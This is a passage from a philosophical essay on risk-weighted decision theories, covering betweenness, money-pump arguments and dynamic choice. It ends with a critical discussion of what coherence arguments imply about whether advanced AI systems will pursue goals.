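*Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* (Doody 2023) gives an example that supports betweenness. You think a horse has a 25% chance of winning. One bet pays 4 units of utility if it wins and 2 if it loses, and another pays 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. Under REU with r(p) = p², both bets are worth 2.125, but a coin toss between them is worth only 2.031. The toss has the same average payoff as each bet, 2.5, and the same variance, 0.75. Buchak defines risk aversion by comparing a gamble with its mean-preserving spreads, which spread out its payoffs around the same average. The toss isn't a mean-preserving spread of either bet. When you are indifferent between two options, it seems permissible to let a coin decide, but REU forbids it here.

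Buchak rejects expected utility theory because an agent may care about a gamble as a whole, like the person who wants to be sure of one cup of coffee. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she argues that utilities and probabilities do not determine how far an agent should prioritise a guarantee over a chance of something better. In an example from the *Precis*, a risky start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull, stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up is worth 3.10 to someone with the risk function r(p) = p², and 4.88 to someone with r(p) = √p. These two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is and still reasonably choose differently.

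On this view, the coin toss between the sure 0.25 and the even chance is, unsurprisingly, worse than both. The sure option is attractive because it rules out getting nothing, and the even chance is attractive because it gives a 50% chance of the best outcome. The toss has a 25% chance of nothing and only a 25% chance of the best outcome, so an agent who cares about guarantees can coherently dislike it. Such an agent also cares about things that variance doesn't measure, so Doody's equal variances don't settle the question either.

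Chew and colleagues had already described a more general reason to reject betweenness. Suppose a ball drawn from an urn determines which of two equally good lotteries you will play. You may not care which colour leads to which lottery, but you may still care that there is a draw, because it adds uncertainty that neither lottery had. This makes violations of betweenness understandable, but it is still odd to care about the draw when either result gives you a lottery you would have been content to choose. Whether that matters depends on how a rational agent should plan a sequence of choices.

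In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak also defends REU against Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs, who argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Their argument would also rule out weighted utility, so Williamson and Bottomley cannot rely on it.

### When the toss itself matters

Betweenness is harder to defend when randomising seems valuable for its own sake. Suppose a parent has one concert ticket and two children with equal claims to it. Giving the ticket to either child would be equally good, but the parent would rather toss a coin than pick one. This preference seems reasonable, but it violates betweenness if the only outcomes are "the first child goes" and "the second child goes".

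REU cannot explain the parent's preference for a toss either. Both outcomes have the same utility, so there is no difference for the risk function to discount, and every toss has the same value as handing over the ticket directly. The natural explanation is that the outcomes leave out whether the child who goes without the ticket had a chance at it, which a fair toss provides and a direct choice by the parent does not. If we include this in the outcomes, the toss is no longer a mixture of the two original options, so betweenness doesn't apply to it.

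Redescription seemed suspicious as a defence of independence because it could rescue any axiom from any preference. It is easier to justify here because the parent can explain what the toss gives the children. Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, develop the idea systematically by giving agents utilities for chances as well as for ordinary outcomes. There is also evidence that people value fair chances. In the experiment reported in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, subjects who had to distribute serious harm between groups sometimes ranked equal chances above the best outcome, depending on how much value they would lose by tossing a coin.

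The ticket case therefore shows that betweenness is plausible only if the outcomes include everything the agent cares about, such as fairness. It does not support an REU agent's dislike of tossing a coin between two bets on a horse, since nobody has a claim to either bet.

### Whether people obey betweenness

In a simple test of betweenness, people choose between a lottery P and a mixture of P and Q, and then between the mixture and Q. Someone who takes the mixture both times, or rejects it both times, violates betweenness. Random answers would produce a violation half the time.

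Chew and colleagues review some early tests of betweenness. In 1976 Clyde Coombs and Lily Huang found violations in 45% of cases. Of these violations, 59% favoured the mixture and 41% went against it. In 1986 Chew and William Waller tested betweenness together with the Allais and common-ratio choices. Their results, from 56 observations, varied with the outcomes offered.

| Possible outcomes | Favoured the mixture | Rejected the mixture |
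|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 100 | 32% | 0% |
| −40, 0, 60 | 21% | 11% |
| −100, −40, 0 | 11% | 21% |
| 10,000, 27,000, 30,000 | 19% | 4% |
| 0, 10,000, 20,000 | 22% | 3% |
| −5,000, 0, 15,000 | 5% | 11% |

The violation totals are all below what random answers would give, so they don't by themselves show that people violate betweenness on purpose. The direction of the violations is more informative, because random errors would not obviously make people favour mixtures when all the outcomes are gains and reject them when all the outcomes are losses.

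*Violations of the Betweenness Axiom and Nonlinearity in Probability* (Camerer and Ho, 1994) found that violations of betweenness were widespread and that intransitive preferences did not explain them. The violations were less systematic when subjects saw the mixture as a two-stage lottery. This matters for the normative debate because some subjects who seem to reject betweenness may not recognise the reduced lottery as a mixture of the other two.

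Camerer and Ho also fitted three theories to data from nine studies. One was Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, which satisfies betweenness. Of the other two, one transforms separate probabilities and the other transforms cumulative probabilities. Each theory adds one parameter to expected utility theory and fitted the data much better than expected utility did. Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994), in *Comonotonic Independence*, read these results as strongly favouring rank-dependent theories over betweenness theories, but did not consider the evidence for rank dependence over expected utility conclusive.

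More recent work has looked at whether people like to randomise. Phade and Anantharam cite a 2017 study by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva among those that found violations of betweenness. Agranov and Ortoleva told subjects they would face the same question several times in a row, and most still varied their answers. People who like mixtures would do this, but indifferent people might too. Indifference is a harder explanation to sustain for the preference for mixtures that McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found in a 2026 study.

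These results count against weighted utility as a description of behaviour, but they don't support Buchak's standard example of a risk-avoidant agent. An agent with a convex risk function such as r(p) = p² never prefers a mixture of equally good lotteries to the lotteries themselves, but in many of the violations people do prefer the mixture. Rank-dependent theories that overweight small probabilities can explain some of these preferences, as Prelec's lotteries show. But Chew and colleagues point out that no rank-dependent agent can be risk averse and also strictly prefer mixtures of equally good lotteries. They think a theory should allow both, because disliking risk and disliking randomisation are different attitudes.

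### A weaker condition than betweenness

Their alternative, mixture symmetry, requires that if P and Q are equally good, any mixture giving P a probability below one half is as good as some mixture giving P a probability above one half. Given continuity and respect for dominance, this is equivalent to requiring that swapping the probabilities of P and Q makes a mixture neither better nor worse. For example, a mixture with a 0.3 probability of P and a 0.7 probability of Q is as good as one with a 0.7 probability of P and a 0.3 probability of Q. Unlike betweenness, mixture symmetry allows both mixtures to be better than P and Q, or both to be worse.

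Preferences that satisfy mixture symmetry can follow a betweenness theory for some lotteries and quadratic utility for others. Quadratic utility gives a number φ(x, y) to each pair of outcomes and averages it over two independent draws from the lottery:

V(P) = the sum of pᵢpⱼφ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j.

If φ is the smaller of the two utilities, this is REU with r(p) = p², and the agent dislikes mixing. With some other choices of φ, the agent is still risk averse but likes mixing. This happens, for example, when V is the product of two expected utilities whose utility functions are positive, increasing and concave.

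In the triangle, the theory allows an agent to favour mixtures among the better lotteries, be neutral in a middle region, and avoid mixtures among the worse ones. This broadly matches Chew and Waller's results, in which people favoured mixtures of gains and rejected mixtures of losses. The same formula can represent the preferences of the parent with the concert ticket. Let φ be 1 when both draws give the ticket to the same child and 1.5 when they give it to different children. If the first child gets the ticket with probability p, the value is 1 + p(1 − p), which is highest for a fair toss.

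## Whether an agent that gives up independence can be exploited

A coherence argument is meant to show that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility will choose a course of action it considers worse than another available to it. The argument for independence has two premises.

1. An agent that violates independence will, in some sequence of choices it knows about in advance, pay for something it could have kept for free.
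2. Preferences that lead an agent to do this are irrational.

If both are true, weighted utility is not a theory of rational choice, because independence is the only one of the four axioms it gives up. Most of the dispute is about how an agent that violates independence would behave in such a sequence.

### From following a plan to independence

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from two conditions on how an agent acts over time. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, explain the result with two decision trees. In one, the agent simply chooses between P and Q. In the other, it reaches that choice with probability α and otherwise gets R. The conditions are:

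- The agent ranks plans by the final probabilities they produce, and carries out the best one.
- What it chooses at any point depends only on what it can still reach. This is decision-tree separability, which Hammond calls consequentialism.

If the agent prefers P to Q, then by separability it also takes P in the second tree. Since it is carrying out its best plan, αP + (1 − α)R must be at least as good as αQ + (1 − α)R, as independence requires. If the agent's preferences also satisfy continuity and respect dominance, it maximises expected utility.

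The weighted-utility agent from the Allais example cannot meet both conditions. It prefers a sure $1M to K, the 10/11 chance of $5M. Suppose it has an 11% chance of getting to choose between them and otherwise gets nothing. Before the draw, planning to take K is equivalent to L4, worth 0.0526, and planning to take the $1M is equivalent to L3, worth 0.0495, so the agent prefers the plan to take K. But if the draw succeeds, it prefers the $1M.

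### How the agent loses money

Suppose the agent doesn't look ahead and starts with an 11% chance of $1M. For a small fee, a trader replaces this with an 11% chance of K, which the agent prefers. If the draw succeeds, the trader offers $1M in exchange for K, and the agent accepts. Whether or not the draw succeeds, the agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, minus the fee.

Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, proves that this problem is general. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and respect dominance, but violate independence, there is some risky starting position from which an outsider can sometimes gain money and never lose any. The outsider must be able to see how the agent's original risk turns out.

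An agent that looks ahead would refuse the trader's first offer, because it would foresee handing K back. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a money pump that works on such an agent. The agent starts with an 11% chance of K and knows that, if the draw succeeds, it can swap K for the million. It predicts that it will swap, so it values its position as an 11% chance of $1M, at 0.0495. An exploiter offers to remove the later swap for a fee. If the fee lowers the utility of every outcome by c and leaves the weights unchanged, accepting is worth 0.0526 − c, so the agent will pay any fee for which c is below about 0.003. It then has an 11% chance of K, which it could have had for free by turning down the swap.

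To conclude that the agent's preferences are irrational, Gustafsson needs these premises:

- Decision-tree separability holds.
- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.
- An agent that prefers one option to another would still prefer it after some small loss.
- A rational agent that knows the whole decision problem doesn't pay for what it could keep by refusing every offer.
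- If some preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in a possible situation, those preferences are always irrational.
- The situation described is possible.

Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle to the list to cover agents for whom mixing turns a strict preference into indifference. Weighted utility already satisfies completeness and transitivity.

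He also gives a money pump for the original Allais choices. A fair coin gives the agent L3 on heads and L2 on tails. After heads the agent would pay a fee to swap L3 for L4, and after tails it would pay a fee to swap L2 for L1. But the swaps achieve nothing overall, because the coin toss gives a 5% chance of $5M, a 50% chance of $1M and a 45% chance of nothing with or without them. An agent that foresees the swaps will therefore pay a smaller fee at the start to prevent them. If the fee for each swap lowers the worked agent's utility by 0.0015, it will accept a fee that lowers its utility by 0.001 to avoid the offers.

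### What betweenness protects against

Green's result is different when the agent starts with a sure sum. The agent can then be led to a dominated outcome only if it sometimes prefers a mixture of two gambles to either one, which betweenness rules out.

For example, take a rank-dependent agent that values every dollar equally, has the risk function r(p) = √p, and owns $75. A trader offers to replace the $75 with a coin toss between two options: $70.71 for sure, and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The agent values each option at $70.71, but it values the toss at

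√0.75 × 70.71 + √0.25 × 29.29 = $75.88,

so it accepts. If the toss yields the gamble, the trader buys it back for $70.72. The agent ends up with about $71 whatever happens, and the trader can start again with every sum reduced by 6%. Foresight would protect this agent too, since it would keep its $75 if it expected the buy-back. A weighted-utility agent that respects dominance doesn't need foresight here. Green proves that, from a sure sum, no series of offers it finds acceptable can lead it to a dominated result.

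An agent with r(p) = p² is also safe from this trader, because it never prefers mixtures. Its difficulty is the opposite one, which Gul and Lantto's main theorem brings out. They consider agents that carry out their best plan and whose preferences are continuous and respect dominance. For these agents, betweenness is equivalent to each of three conditions:

- If a lottery was among the best options at the start, and the agent later faces a choice among some of the original options that includes it, choosing it is still optimal.
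- If two plans are both optimal, so is any plan that follows one of them in some circumstances and the other in the rest.
- In each decision tree the agent acts like an expected utility maximiser, though its utility function may vary from tree to tree.

Gul and Lantto illustrate the second condition with a journey to work. Suppose you think it is optimal to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, and also optimal to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then it should also be optimal to drive if it rains and walk if it is sunny. The condition lets you decide what to do in the rain without first deciding what to do in the sun.

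The agent with r(p) = p² can't do this, because it dislikes randomizing between equally good options. It has to match its choice after heads to the one it would have made after tails.

The theorem assumes that the agent carries out its best plan, so it doesn't show that betweenness protects an agent from Gustafsson's pump. The first condition also allows the switch from K to the million, because at the start the agent could get only an 11% chance of the million, not a sure million.

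### Whether to keep to the plan

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) report in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that theorists' conclusions range from Hammond's, that only expected utility is consistent over time, to Mark Machina's, that consistency places no restriction on preferences. The theorists disagree because they make different assumptions about later choices.

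Machina argued in 1989 that separability over time assumes what critics of independence deny. In his view, a risk that the agent has run still counts after it has passed. An agent that has survived an 89% risk of nothing should therefore choose between the million and K as it would between L3 and L4. It then takes K as planned and never needs to pay to bind itself. But it would take the million if offered the same choice without the draw, so what it should do now depends on its past risks. The theory then needs to explain which of the many risks in an agent's past still matter.

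The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which leads to the same action for a different reason. A resolute agent carries out the plan that was best at the start, even though it would now prefer the million.

Gustafsson considers several ways to make sense of this and rejects them all:

- If the agent still prefers the million, taking K means choosing what it considers worse, all things considered. The plan was better than having no plan, but that is no longer the comparison it faces.
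- If making the plan changes its preferences, it escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences that the argument called irrational.
- If making the plan removes its ability to switch, it has an extra option at the start that the original problem did not include, and this option may have a cost.
- If it cares about keeping to plans for their own sake, it is letting a sunk cost guide its choice.

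These objections depend on separability, so they won't persuade someone who agrees with Machina. But resolute choice fits badly with the usual reason for the Allais choices. People take L1 because it guarantees a million. Once the draw has succeeded, they can have a guaranteed million, but resolute choice requires them to gamble instead. It is hard to see why a guarantee should matter less because it was unavailable earlier.

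An agent can avoid some apparent exploitation without being resolute. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, discusses Jacob, an REU agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally. One bookmaker will sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. Another will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob judges the offers separately, he values the bet at only 9 cents and would need 51 cents to sell it without owning it, so he refuses both offers and misses a sure gain of 40 cents. Buchak replies that he should consider the offers together, buy the bet and then sell it. This works because Jacob still wants to sell once he owns the bet, whereas the agent in Gustafsson's pump no longer wants to carry out the last step of its best plan.

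A sophisticated chooser predicts that it will switch, and pays the fee. Some defenders say that it escapes money pumps because it never abandons a plan it has adopted. By Gustafsson's definition it is money-pumped, since it knew the whole problem and paid for something it could have kept for free. One can object that the free plan was not available, because the agent knew it would not follow that plan. Gustafsson answers that paying may well be sensible given the agent's preferences, but that those preferences made paying necessary.

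That answer is right about the source of the loss, but it doesn't settle whether the loss is a reason to change one's preferences. The agent in the worked example loses at most 0.003 in this pump, on a scale where $5M is worth 1. Someone who cares about guarantees might reasonably accept an occasional loss of this size.

Dekel and colleagues describe another way out, in which the agent works backwards through the tree and replaces each later lottery with a sure sum it finds equally good, instead of reducing multi-stage lotteries to their final probabilities. When it sees the stages, the agent then prefers an 11% chance of the million to an 11% chance of K, so its plan agrees with its later choice. It can still choose L4 over L3 when they appear as plain lists of probabilities. Conlisk's subjects behaved somewhat like this. The drawback of this approach as a theory of rational choice is that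 the agent's preference depends on how someone divides the same risk into stages.

### Long runs of choices

Another challenge to REU is that it differs little from expected utility theory if the agent considers its choices together. An agent like Jacob, with r(p) = p², refuses an even chance of winning $2 or losing $1, because the bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −$0.25. A hundred independent bets like this have an expected total of $50 and a standard deviation of $15. With this r, the REU of a lottery is the expected value of the worse of two draws, so the series is worth about 50 − 15/√π, or $41.50. With 10,000 bets, the value per bet is $0.49, close to its expected value of $0.50.

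The agent therefore acts much like an expected utility maximiser if it judges the series as a whole and keeps to its plan. If it decides one bet at a time, it refuses the last bet, whatever has happened before. Knowing this, it treats the second-to-last bet as the last and refuses that too, and so on back to the start, so it turns down a series it would have liked to accept.

For ordinary risks, weighted utility is even closer to expected utility. If the worst possible outcome has utility 0, w(x)u(x) must rise with x to respect dominance, so the weight cannot fall proportionally faster than utility rises. The value of a lottery with only positive utilities is therefore never below their harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/u. Suppose the agent has $200, values every dollar equally, and regards having nothing as the worst outcome. The hundred bets give it an expected final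 wealth of $250 and a harmonic mean of about $249. Even a single bet is worth taking, so the agent doesn't end up refusing the series one bet at a time.

The weights can matter much only when the lottery has a real chance of an outcome close to the worst, as L2, L3 and L4 do. The long-run argument therefore does not apply to Allais's one-off choices.

### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

Writers on AI safety often use coherence arguments to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the standard claim that an entity whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory is liable to lose things it values. From this, writers usually infer that sufficiently capable systems will come to maximise expected utility, and will pursue goals and acquire resources accordingly.

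Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a formula from axioms. It is not about losses, so it does not prove that an agent that gives up independence can be exploited, though people sometimes present this claim as a theorem. Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but only with further premises such as separability. Later work by Hammond comes closer to proving the claim. He defines "prerationality", a condition about avoiding regrettable consequences in decision trees, and proves that it requires completeness, transitivity and independence. Someone who rejects separability can still ask why a rational agent must satisfy that condition.

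Critics of the AI argument have concentrated on completeness. An agent that neither prefers one of two options nor finds them equally good can avoid many losses by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and it can do so without acting against any preference. This policy doesn't help the weighted-utility agent, because it allows swapping K for the million. To keep to its best plan, that agent would have to refuse something it strictly prefers. Completeness and independence therefore need separate defences, and showing that completeness is optional does not refute Gustafsson's basic argument for independence.

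AI Impacts itself draws a weaker conclusion, that the possibility of loss puts some pressure on a system to become more coherent. The system will change in response only if it can detect the problem, stands to lose enough to care, wants to avoid the loss, and can alter its preferences. The page's example is an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and pays to trade around this cycle. A weighted-utility agent has no such cycle in its preferences. Its losses depend on particular sequences of risks and offers, and it could avoid them by finding a cheap way to commit itself, without changing how it values lotteries. The pressure towards independence is therefore likely to be weaker than the pressure against cycles.

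A system that kept violating independence despite this pressure could be just as goal-directed. A weighted-utility agent ranks every option and maximises a single function, V. If it respects dominance, it will take resources that improve its chances of reaching every level of outcome, as an expected utility maximiser would. It may also have an extra reason to restrict its own future choices, since it will sometimes pay to do so. Conversely, AI Impacts points out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that ranks the agent's actual history highest. Knowing whether an AI system satisfies independence is therefore little help in predicting whether it will pursue goals in the way that worries safety researchers.
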